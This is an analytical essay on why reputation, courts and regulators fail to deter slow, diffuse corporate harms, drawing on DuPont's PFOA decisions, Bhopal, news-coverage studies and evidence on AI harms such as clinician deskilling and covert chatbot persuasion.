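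When three factories near a town release equal amounts of the same solvent, the chance that any one of them made a given patient ill is a third, which is again too low to hold it liable. A few American courts have dealt with this by making each producer pay according to its share of the market, most famously for DES, a pregnancy drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it. But this works only if someone has already identified the substance. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, put the number of chemicals on the market at close to 85,000, with about 1,500 new ones each year, and note that victims usually do not know the substance exists.

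### What DuPont decided in 1984

Shapira and Zingales mainly study PFOA, a chemical that the American company DuPont used to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents, which they used to reconstruct what its managers knew at the time.

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two had defects of the same kind. Seven births are too few to prove anything, but DuPont's guidelines treated a rate of 20% as alarming. The company moved women out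 of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. That May, senior managers met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the managers chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

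The meeting record lists the incinerator's cost as $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales compared these costs with the other sums at stake, all converted to their value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements up to 2017 | about $100 million |
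| Incinerator | $18.8 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers six diseases among the 70,000 people nearest the plant, and leaves out environmental damage and the suffering caused by illness. Even so, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the estimated harm, and DuPont could have prevented most of the damage while still making Teflon.

Shareholders, however, stood to gain from the incinerator only if DuPont was eventually caught, in which case it would have saved them about 100 million dollars in legal costs. At a cost of 18.8 million dollars, it was worthwhile for them only if the chance of being caught was above about 19%.

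This calculation favors the view that DuPont should have been deterred, because it assumes the managers foresaw the legal bill perfectly. But it also assumes a damaged reputation would cost nothing. If DuPont had expected to lose another 100 million dollars of business (in 1984 value), the threshold would have fallen to about 9%.

### A penalty thirty-three years away

DuPont's legal bill came to over $1.1 billion in nominal dollars, but only $100 million after discounting, because most of it came so late. Shapira and Zingales used a discount rate of 9.8% a year, the return on US Treasury bills in 1984. At that rate, the largest payment, a $670 million settlement in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984. The 2005 payments came to some $470 million but were worth about $67 million, because they were made twelve years earlier. The tally stops in 2017, but another $1 billion paid in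 2025 would have added only about $22 million.

The managers had even less reason to worry than the company did. A dollar payable in 2017 was worth about 4.6 cents to DuPont in 1984. A manager with a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year has about a 3% chance of still being there after 33 years. If a penalty affects her only if she is still there, that dollar is worth about a seventh of a cent to her.

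Owning shares should in principle correct this for managers, because the price will fall as soon as investors foresee a penalty, while the managers still hold them. DuPont's directors and executives owned shares and options, but investors could not foresee a penalty for pollution they had never heard of.

The decision did not damage the managers' reputations later in life either. Serious press coverage began in 2003, by which time 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that linked the other ten to PFOA. They also searched for coverage of the executives who had sent or received the internal documents, and found that reporters had named only the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop.

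A company can also pass a reputational problem to another company. In 2015, shortly before it lost the first of a series of test cases, DuPont moved the business that handled PFOA into a new company, Chemours. The judge made clear that the move would not necessarily protect DuPont from legal liability, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim that PFOA was the main reason for the split. But DuPont could now refer reporters' questions about the trials to Chemours.

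### Why courts, regulators and reputation failed together

Lawsuits, regulators and the threat of damage to companies' reputations all failed for decades in the case of PFOA, though people tend to assume that one of these will work where another fails. They failed largely because all three depended on information that DuPont and 3M had and almost nobody else did.

Regulators had little power to get evidence about PFOA's risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted it and other chemicals already in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could demand tests of these chemicals only if it already had evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence had to come mainly from the manufacturers. State regulators also had reason to be lenient, because DuPont was one of the few local employers that might later hire a chemist. The West Virginia official who signed the first agreement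 with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry it out.

Reputation could not restrain DuPont until news of the pollution spread, and it spread slowly. The Tennants, a farming family, began to suspect the plant in the mid-1990s, after their cattle drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill and died. Local newspapers relied on DuPont's advertising, and victims said no local journalist would take up the story. Neighbours who relied on the plant for work shunned the Tennants in church. National reporters became interested only after lawsuits produced documents they could safely quote. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation is a poor deterrent when harms are "delayed, dispersed, and probabilistic".

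The courts eventually made DuPont pay, but through an unlikely series of events. The Tennants found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies. He noticed a passing mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. Careless emails by one of DuPont's lawyers showed that senior managers had known about the danger. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a hazardous substance claim the cost of medical check-ups without proving illness. Minnesota had no such rule, and a case there against 3M over the same pollution stalled.

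Bilott's team drew on the 70 million dollars from a settlement to offer residents 400 dollars each for giving blood and answering questions, instead of dividing the money among them. About 65,000 people took part, which gave the study a large enough sample. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six diseases. It estimated that exposure had roughly doubled the rate of kidney cancer, adding about 21 cases a year in the area. For testicular cancer, the low-end estimate was one extra case a year, too few for any local doctor to recognise a pattern.

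Shapira and Zingales argue that each of these four strokes of luck was improbable, and that even if each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was only about 6%, well below 19%. This is less convincing than it looks, because it gives the odds of only this route to exposure, and there may have been others. For instance, Bilott connected PFOA with the dead cattle only because 3M had announced that it would stop making the chemical, after one of its employees reported concerns to the regulator.

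Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA briefly offered reduced penalties to companies that admitted to unreported risks. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. The chance of being caught in 1984 was therefore probably low, but nobody knows what DuPont's managers thought it was, or whether they considered it at all. According to the record of the May meeting, there was a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard. The record left out important findings, so some of the people there may honestly have believed that there was little to be caught for.

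Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was rich, long-established and proud of its reputation, the kind of company that ought to be easiest to deter. The PFOA case is good evidence that all the checks can fail at once, but a single case cannot show how often they do.

### How wrongdoing is forgotten

Once people know about a harm, they still have to remember it long enough to hold the company responsible. In *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility*, Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues (2016) argue that companies can make people forget sooner by doing "forgetting work". Straight after a scandal, a company may try to change what people think the scandal was about. When British supermarkets turned out to be selling horse meat as beef in 2013, one large grocer bought newspaper advertisements saying that the meat was no danger to health. That was true, but customers had been deceived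 about what they were eating.

Later, the company may try to silence people who keep the memory of the harm alive, or remove reminders of it. Nestlé hired a security firm to infiltrate a campaign group. As part of a redevelopment, an Australian steel company took down monuments to workers who had died in accidents. *Forgetting corporate irresponsibility* (2024), a case study of the Kalamazoo River oil spill, adds that political activity can give a company the power to silence people who remember.

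This is a theory illustrated with examples, and none of these papers measured how much faster people forget when a company tries to make them forget. Mena and colleagues expect such efforts to fail when the harm is great, the blame is clear, the victims are organised and records are plentiful. BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico met most of those conditions, and the company's measured reputation was still impaired seven years later.

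A slow and diffuse harm is less likely to be remembered, because it has no anniversary and its victims may never learn that they have anything in common. Mena and colleagues cite research on American coal mining that found companies remembered large disasters but soon forgot smaller accidents. PFOA may be an exception, because the lawsuits over it produced a public archive of DuPont's papers and led to a Hollywood film.

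### Loss of skill among people who use AI

AI could cause harms of the same kind. For example, professionals who rely on it might gradually lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In a Polish study, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards.

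If AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, six more patients in every hundred went home with an adenoma that their doctor would once have found. Any resulting cancer would appear years later. The patient could not know that her doctor used to be better at finding adenomas, and would be more likely to blame the doctor or bad luck than the company that made the software.

But the evidence that AI caused it is weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they had, only nineteen doctors took part, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

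A Norwegian trial has since tested whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI and showed no significant change after they stopped.

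These results make a large loss of skill less likely but don't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors had used the AI for only 100 to 312 colonoscopies each, so the trial is weak evidence of what happens after ten years. A hospital that always uses the AI might still benefit overall even if its doctors lost some skill. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

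Outside medicine, the best experiments cover short periods. *Brainrot* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, especially if they had used it passively. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports randomised experiments in mathematics and reading in which people gave up sooner and did worse on their own straight after brief AI help. These results are good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but they do not show a lasting loss of skills people already had.

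### Gradual influence on opinion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could in principle nudge the opinions of millions of people without their noticing. This would be an extremely diffuse harm. A shift from 50% to 51% could decide a referendum, yet by the rule of thumb above, a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers would need about 40,000 people per group to detect it. (Experiments that record each person's opinion beforehand can manage with fewer.)

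Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in an experiment with 3,160 people, described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

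The main reason for the gap is probably that people seldom talk to chatbots about economic policy, and a chatbot cannot make them do so. AI can persuade people who are willing to listen, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found it better at this than human experts. The evidence for harm through covert, gradual influence is currently weak, at least over two months and on one subject. A one-point effect would still matter if it were real and reached enough people, and outsiders would be least likely to discover an effect of this kind.

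### Harm with several contributors

When a doctor works alone and makes a mistake, it is clear who made it. Sánchez points out that when AI is involved, responsibility spreads across the developer, the organisation that deployed the system and the person using it. Suppose one company's model transcribes a patient's account of her symptoms, a second company's summarises the transcript, and a third's uses the summary to decide how urgently she needs to be seen. If each model loses a little information and she is injured because she waits too long, she may be unable to show that any one of the three companies, or the hospital that combined their products, probably caused the injury.

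Sánchez describes a real example of how such a failure could go unnoticed. Hospitals were already using a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model rated the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Routine use had not revealed the problem, presumably because a missed case of sepsis looks much the same whether the software or the doctor missed it. Other experiments in the review found that doctors became much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions, so the doctor and the software can also fail together.

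This is solid evidence that a deployed system can perform badly without its users realising, but it doesn't show how many patients were injured. Of the three kinds of AI harm considered here, harm with several contributors has the least direct evidence. That may be partly because such harm is hard to trace, but the evidence would look the same if the harm were rare.

### Whether exposure comes in time

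The truth about PFOA did come out, which is a fair point in defense of reputation as a safeguard. Bilott's lawsuits produced documents that attracted reporters, the coverage brought in the EPA, and all of this encouraged more victims to sue. The first case also made later ones easier. Lawyers used evidence from DuPont's files against 3M, and people have since sued companies over related chemicals. AI companies may be easier to investigate than chemical companies, because software can record what it does, provided that someone stores the record and lets outsiders see it.

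After DuPont found PFOA in the tap water in 1984, it took 19 years for the national press to give it serious attention, 28 for scientists to confirm the link with disease and 33 for DuPont to pay the largest settlement. Mena and colleagues describe an oil spill at San Luis Obispo in California that employees did not report for nearly forty years. Both harms were eventually exposed, but nobody can say how many similar ones remain undiscovered, so the known delays probably understate the problem.

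Late exposure can still deter a company if the exposure is certain. If DuPont's managers had been sure they would eventually pay, the legal bill, discounted for the long delay, would have been about 100 million dollars, over five times the price of the incinerator. That would not have persuaded them to give up PFOA and 1.1 billion dollars of profit. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if the same payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth 255 million dollars in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself if the chance of being caught was above 7.4%.

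Exposure may also come too late to affect the product that did the harm. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial began in November 2021, and its results appeared in June 2026. It took that long to test for loss of skill from one version of one AI tool, even with willing doctors and a national registry that already collected the data. Developers often replace general-purpose AI models within a year.

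## Harms to people the company does not depend on

DuPont's neighbours waited decades for redress because almost nobody knew what was in their water. Other harms are public, and there is little doubt about which company caused them, but the company still loses little because the victims have no power over it. In the formula for expected backlash, the chances of notice (n) and tracing (t) are high for these harms, but either the chance of a damaging reaction (r) or the resulting loss (L) is small.

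### What gives a victim weight

Customers can put pressure on a company most directly, because they can take their money elsewhere. In the share-price studies, companies lost reputation mainly when they harmed people who could do this. Voters can also put pressure on a company, but more slowly, through politicians. A politician may open an inquiry into a factory that has poisoned her constituents, but she has less reason to do so for migrants or people in another country. Victims with access to a court can make the company pay directly, if a lawyer will take the case and the court awards enough to matter to the company. Victims who can reach a journalist may get readers angry on their behalf, and some of those readers will be customers or voters.

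Readers tend to care more about people like themselves. A victim who resembles the company's customers can therefore benefit from those customers' buying power without being a customer.

These advantages usually go together. Someone with money can hire a lawyer and probably knows somebody who knows a reporter. In the earlier invented example, kitchen fires that did 100 million dollars of damage to customers had an expected backlash of about 118 million. Suppose the same damage fell on a shanty town beside the company's overseas factory. The fires would be just as easy to notice and trace, but the chance of a costly reaction might be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the loss 20 million dollars instead of 200 million. The expected backlash would then be about 1.5 million dollars, so the company would lose money by spending 2 million to prevent the fires.

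### How attention is rationed

Even people who could punish a company often don't. They have to notice the misconduct, judge that the company was at fault, and decide that acting is worth the trouble. A pension-fund manager may miss the story, accept that a contractor was to blame, or blame the company and keep the shares anyway. If she has an even chance of getting past each step, she acts on one case in eight.

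What people notice depends heavily on what journalists choose to report. The best measurements of that choice come from natural disasters, which researchers can compare by the number of deaths. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined 5,212 disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, recording whether the main American television networks covered each one and whether the US government sent relief. It then estimated how many deaths each kind of disaster would need to have the same chance of coverage, given the same country, date and number of people affected.

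| Type of disaster | Share covered by US networks | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

They also calculated that for every death in a European disaster, it took 3 deaths in South or Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific to get equal coverage.

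These ratios are much less precise than they look. A tenfold rise in deaths added only about ten percentage points to the chance of coverage, so offsetting even a moderate difference between two kinds of disaster takes a very large increase in deaths. A small error in that difference therefore changes the ratio greatly. Judging by the published standard errors, the figure of 45 for Africa could be anywhere from about 12 to 160. The figure for food shortages, which rests on only 38 cases, could be too high or too low by a factor of 25. But even the low ends of these ranges are large.

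Coverage also depended on what else was in the news. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the networks covered the shooting but not the storm. A year earlier they had covered an Indian storm of about the same size, and its victims received American relief, while those of the 1999 storm did not. Because two storms are weak evidence, Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games, which fill the news but don't affect how badly disaster victims need help. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths as one at other times to have the same chance of relief. For borderline newsworthy disasters, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, since many were certain to get relief, or certain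 not to, regardless of coverage.

The networks of that period have lost much of their audience, but the pattern seems to have lasted. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign coverage still favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold.

Disaster victims can get less news coverage even from journalists in their own country. According to the Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *The Politics of Disaster Coverage*, the three American network newscasts gave 186 minutes to Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. They gave 272 minutes to Hurricane Harvey in Texas that year, and had given 1,153 to Katrina in 2005. Puerto Ricans are US citizens, but those who live on the island cannot vote for president. Maria killed nearly 3,000 people by the official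 estimate, far more than Harvey. Most of them died gradually over the months without reliable electricity, and the government did not publish that estimate for almost a year. The low coverage may therefore be due as much to the kind of harm as to who suffered it.

Journalists cover some companies' misconduct more than others'. *When Does Corporate Social Irresponsibility Become News?* (Stäbler and Fischer, 2020) examined 1,054 cases of misconduct and 77 leading news outlets in five countries. On average, an outlet covered one case in five, but only one in ten if the company advertised exclusively with that outlet. Up to 39% more outlets covered a case if it involved a strong, well-known brand, and 80% more if a foreign brand had misbehaved in the outlets' own country. The US stock market reacted only when at least four major US outlets covered a case, and the company then lost an average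 of $321 million in value.

Publicity may not have caused all of that loss, because the worst cases probably attract both more reporters and bigger lawsuits. The sample also leaves out misconduct that none of the 77 outlets reported, so it cannot show how much went unreported. But a company that supplies other companies, has no famous brand and operates far from the outlets' readers can reasonably expect less coverage than a famous one that does the same harm.

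### When the local newspaper closes

The only journalist that people living near a plant can realistically reach often works for the local newspaper. Over two decades the circulation of local newspapers in the United States fell by nearly half, and many closed. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) used the closures to test whether companies behave worse when nobody nearby is reporting on them. The study collected 26,450 violations of federal law at 10,647 plants, shops and other sites owned by listed companies, and compared sites that had lost a newspaper with those that had not.

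In the three years after a local newspaper closed, the number of violations rose by 1.1% and the penalties by 15.2%. A town's decline could cause both the closure and the violations, so Heese and colleagues looked for evidence that the closure itself mattered. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and among large or heavily covered companies, which a newspaper would have been most likely to write about. It also appeared when they considered only closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers for reasons unrelated to local factories.

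The study is good evidence that a local newspaper restrains companies, although the 1.1% increase in violations is small. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious. The true effect may be bigger, because the study counts only violations that regulators caught, and regulators may catch fewer without a newspaper to alert them. Heese, quoted by Talking Biz News, explains that a company without local coverage "can pay the penalty to regulators without it affecting your reputation".

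The result is hard to reconcile with the PFOA case, in which local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising and ignored its victims. Both accounts are probably accurate, since a newspaper may report a spill or a fine but be unwilling to investigate the largest employer in town.

### Harm at home and harm abroad

Nardella, Surdu and Brammer (2022), in *What happens abroad, stays abroad?*, tested whether misconduct farther from a company's home does less harm to its reputation. They matched 2,401 reported cases of misconduct at 465 American multinationals with reputation scores given by managers and market analysts, which averaged between 6 and 7 points. Each additional case in the United States was associated with a score 0.039 points lower the next year. The drop was 0.027 points for cases in other Western countries and 0.011 points for cases elsewhere, though the last figure could easily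 be chance.

The difference between home and other Western countries could be due to chance. The difference between home and the rest of the world is harder to dismiss as chance, though it is based on only 148 yearly observations of companies with cases outside the West. The managers and analysts who rated the companies may also follow the American market most closely because the companies earn most of their profits there, and Nardella and colleagues could only partly correct for that.

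The breakdown by type of misconduct supports the idea that harm to customers matters most for reputation. Harm to consumers was associated with a similar drop in reputation scores wherever it happened, while spills and pollution had no clear link with reputation anywhere. Outside the United States, reports of child labour were associated with higher scores. Perhaps the companies had responded well to the accusations, or some raters took cheap labour as a sign of efficiency. With about twenty types of misconduct and three kinds of location, a few odd results would also be expected by chance. One other result does not fit the overall pattern, since harm to employees' health and safety was clearly associated with lower scores only when it happened outside the West.

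### Bhopal

Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and drifted into the crowded, poor districts beside it. Thousands of people died within days. India's government later put the deaths at 5,295, and other estimates exceed 15,000. Union Carbide, an American chemical manufacturer, held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant. It blamed sabotage by a worker, but nobody doubted which plant the gas had come from, and journalists around the world reported the disaster.

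In roughly the first week after the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide lost more than a quarter of its market value, about 1 billion dollars. American lawyers were flying to Bhopal to sign up clients and sue in the United States, where juries could award damages large enough to bankrupt the company.

In 1986 a federal judge in New York ruled that the Bhopal victims' cases belonged in India, which ended their access to American courts. The Indian government had already made itself the victims' only legal representative, and it sued Union Carbide for more than $3 billion. In February 1989 it settled for $470 million without consulting them. Union Carbide's shares rose by about 7% on the news, which suggests that investors had expected the company to pay more. About 570,000 people eventually received compensation. Divided equally among them, the settlement comes to about $820 each before interest.

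Sixteen years later, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP set aside $1.6 billion for claims, or around $1 billion in 1989 prices, more than twice what Union Carbide paid for Bhopal. Some of the gap reflects higher American incomes, because courts base damages partly on lost earnings. But average income in the United States was roughly 65 times India's in 1989, and BP set aside around 750 times as much per death as Union Carbide paid. The comparison is rough, because the people killed in Texas were contract workers at the refinery, not neighbours, and both sums also covered injuries.

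Bhopal cost Union Carbide more than the settlement. The low share price made the company a target for a hostile takeover, and it sold its best-known consumer brands to fight off the bid. The bid also pushed the share price back up within about a year, so the later price does not reliably show what the disaster did to the company's reputation. The difference between the initial loss of 1 billion dollars and the eventual bill of 470 million is clearer evidence. The harm had not shrunk in those four years and, if anything, had grown as more of the injured died.

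### Data workers, neighbours and people flagged by software

The AI industry also harms people its companies do not depend on. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, gives examples from a public register of AI harms that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention. They include a Kenyan who labelled toxic content and a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. Anthropic caused neither harm, so the omission is not surprising, but both cases show how little such victims count when a company assesses its risks.

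Kenyan workers read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and that some said the work had traumatised them. OpenAI needed their labour, which in principle gave them more leverage than an outsider, but they worked for a contractor, Sama, which could replace them, and OpenAI could replace Sama. ChatGPT's users were mostly in other countries and saw nothing of the work. The article drew wide attention, but ChatGPT continued to gain users at a record pace.

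Residents near the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, live in the same country as many of its customers. The company powers a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued, with lawyers from two environmental groups, alleging that xAI was running 27 turbines without the required permits. Bode and Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reported that by June there were 57, in an area where asthma was already unusually common. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Nobody has yet shown in court how many people the turbines have made ill.

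The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that the NAACP's pollution suit threatened national security because the armed forces use the company's AI. In October the department filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). A customer that a company depends on can therefore protect it from people it does not depend on, such as its neighbours, which is the reverse of what defenders of reputational risk hope for.

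The judge rejected the government's attempt to end the suit, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups bringing it. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She found that the Clean Air Act gave the plaintiffs the right to sue, but has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The residents have got this far because the Act lets private citizens enforce pollution limits when regulators do not, and few other people harmed by AI companies have a similar law to rely on.

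When a government agency buys software to detect fraud, the people wrongly accused have no say in whether the agency buys it again. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of benefit fraud using a system built by private contractors. Many lost wages or tax refunds. The agency had little reason to complain to the contractors while it was collecting penalties, and it was the state that paid a $20 million settlement in 2022.

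The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents, many of them from immigrant families, of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after years of work by a few lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. Ministers bore the consequences, however, and a company that sold such a system might have escaped notice.

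### People who do not exist yet

Future people have none of the advantages that lead a company to take a victim into account. They cannot buy, vote, sue or talk to a reporter, and nobody can yet say who they are. If a company buries waste in drums that will start to leak in a hundred years, the people the leak will hurt cannot object when the company chooses the drums. Even if its managers were certain that the leak would then cost the company $1 billion, a discount rate of 10% would reduce that loss to about $73,000 today.

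Living people care about their descendants, and some act for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review the decisions of public bodies and recommend changes, but who has no such power over private companies. Parents and campaigners can also speak for future people, but they have to guess what those people would want, and they bear none of the harm if they give up.

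### When others speak for the victims

A defender of the proxy can answer that victims seldom have to act alone. Campaigners, unions and charities can find journalists and lawyers that victims could not find themselves, and tell customers about harms they would otherwise never have seen.

Reputational pressure worked after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers who sewed for Western brands. Within weeks, international unions and campaign groups had persuaded dozens of clothing companies to sign a legally binding agreement on fire and building safety. More than 200 eventually joined, and independent engineers inspected over 1,600 factories. The unions could take a company to arbitration if it broke its promises, and they did so twice.

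Several things helped the workers. The brands sold directly to the public, and reporters found their labels in the rubble. The brands could also make factories carry out repairs by threatening to buy elsewhere. The campaigners had a plan ready, and they used the few weeks of public attention to get the companies to sign a contract that would still bind them after the attention had gone.

But the same campaigners had offered companies a very similar agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse, and only two had signed. The others joined only after a disaster of that size. Compensation was slower, and the fund for victims did not reach its target of 30 million dollars until June 2015. Nardella and colleagues mention Rana Plaza as a case where the companies' reputations seemed to suffer only modestly, so the brands may have signed mainly because they feared something worse.

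Social media has made it easier for campaigners to reach the public, but also for everyone else. *The Rise and Stall of Stakeholder Influence* argues that people cope with so much information in ways that make most attempts to change companies unlikely to succeed. This claim is theoretical, but it fits Eisensee and Strömberg's findings on disasters during the Olympics.

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for technology companies voted in Nairobi, Kenya, to form a union. They have a harder task than the garment workers because a chatbot has no label identifying who filtered its training data.

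## When protecting the company's reputation replaces preventing harm

A company that fears campaigners, reporters and courts has a reason to prevent harm. It also has a reason to make harm less likely to be noticed, traced to the company or resented. This lowers the expected backlash just as well and often costs less, but it does nothing for the people who get hurt.

### What a million dollars buys

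With p for the probability that the harm happens at all, the formula for expected backlash becomes:

**B = p × n × t × r × L × d**

Safety spending lowers the chance of harm (p). A company can also lower the other terms. If it runs fewer tests, people are less likely to notice the harm (n), and if it mixes its waste with other factories' waste, they are less likely to trace the harm to the company (t). Advertising and donations can reduce the chance of a costly reaction (r). Good lawyers can reduce the loss (L), or postpone it for years with appeals (d).

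Suppose the kitchen fires in the earlier invented example have a 20% chance of happening and would cost the public 100 million dollars. Spending a million dollars on better wiring would cut that chance to 18%. Spending the million on public relations instead would leave the chance of fires at 20% but cut the chance of a costly reaction from 80% to 30%.

| Invented figures | No spending | $1 million on safety | $1 million on public relations |
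|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of the fires | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| r, chance of a costly reaction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **B, expected cost of backlash** | **$23.6 million** | **$21.2 million** | **$8.8 million** |
| Expected cost to the public | $20 million | $18 million | $20 million |

The wiring saves the company about 2.4 million dollars, and the public relations campaign saves it nearly 15 million. Few campaigns work that well, but a weaker one could still save more than the wiring. Because the formula multiplies its terms, only the percentage change in each one matters. The wiring lowers p by a tenth, so the campaign saves more if it lowers r by more than a tenth, from 0.8 to below 0.72.

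The campaign also makes the wiring less worthwhile to the company. Once the company has paid for the campaign, the same wiring would save it only about 0.9 million dollars, less than the wiring costs. The public would still gain 2 million dollars.

Timing also favours public relations, because the company has to pay for the wiring in advance, whether or not there would have been a fire, but can wait for a fire before hiring a crisis consultant. If the chance of fire is 20%, a million-dollar crisis campaign costs an average of 200,000 dollars.

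Some companies donate to good causes to build goodwill before they need it. The donations may do good, but they do not make the companies' products safer. Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett, in *Opportunity Platforms and Safety Nets*, treat corporate good works partly as protection against reputational risk. American school districts suing social media companies allege that TikTok sponsored the National PTA, an association of parents and teachers, and that TikTok officials then wrote that the association would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

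### Michael Power's critique

Michael Power argues that this kind of substitution has spread through organisations of every sort. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) separates primary risks from secondary ones, much as Rothstein and colleagues later separated societal from institutional risks. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is losing money or reputation over the audit. Power thinks it is rational for each audit firm to protect itself, but worrying when the whole profession does so, because society gave it a monopoly on checking accounts.

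Reputation makes the problem worse because a small event can badly damage how the public sees a company. Accountants normally ignore errors too small to matter, but a minor fine can become a scandal if the press takes it up. Staff therefore try to control and document everything. They spend more time proving they followed a procedure and less on the danger the procedure was meant to prevent.

They also write more cautiously to avoid blame, which deprives readers of honest opinions they need. Power's examples include university lecturers, whose references for students became so bland that employers started paying consultants to check applicants instead. He also expected auditors to fall back on standard, uninformative wording in their reports on companies' internal controls.

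Power developed the argument in a 2007 book, which getAbstract's *Organized Uncertainty* summarises as an account of how risk analysis became risk management and then a way of governing organisations. Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) called reputational risk a "pervasive logic of organizing and organizational attention" and used English universities as an example.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Power based part of the 2004 lecture on what he noticed in twenty years of accountancy magazines, and he calls those observations "impressionistic". References may also have become blander because classes grew and lecturers knew their students less well. Power did not measure whether organisations that worry more about their reputation do worse at preventing harm. He accepts that when a company's main asset is its name, managing its reputation is completely rational.

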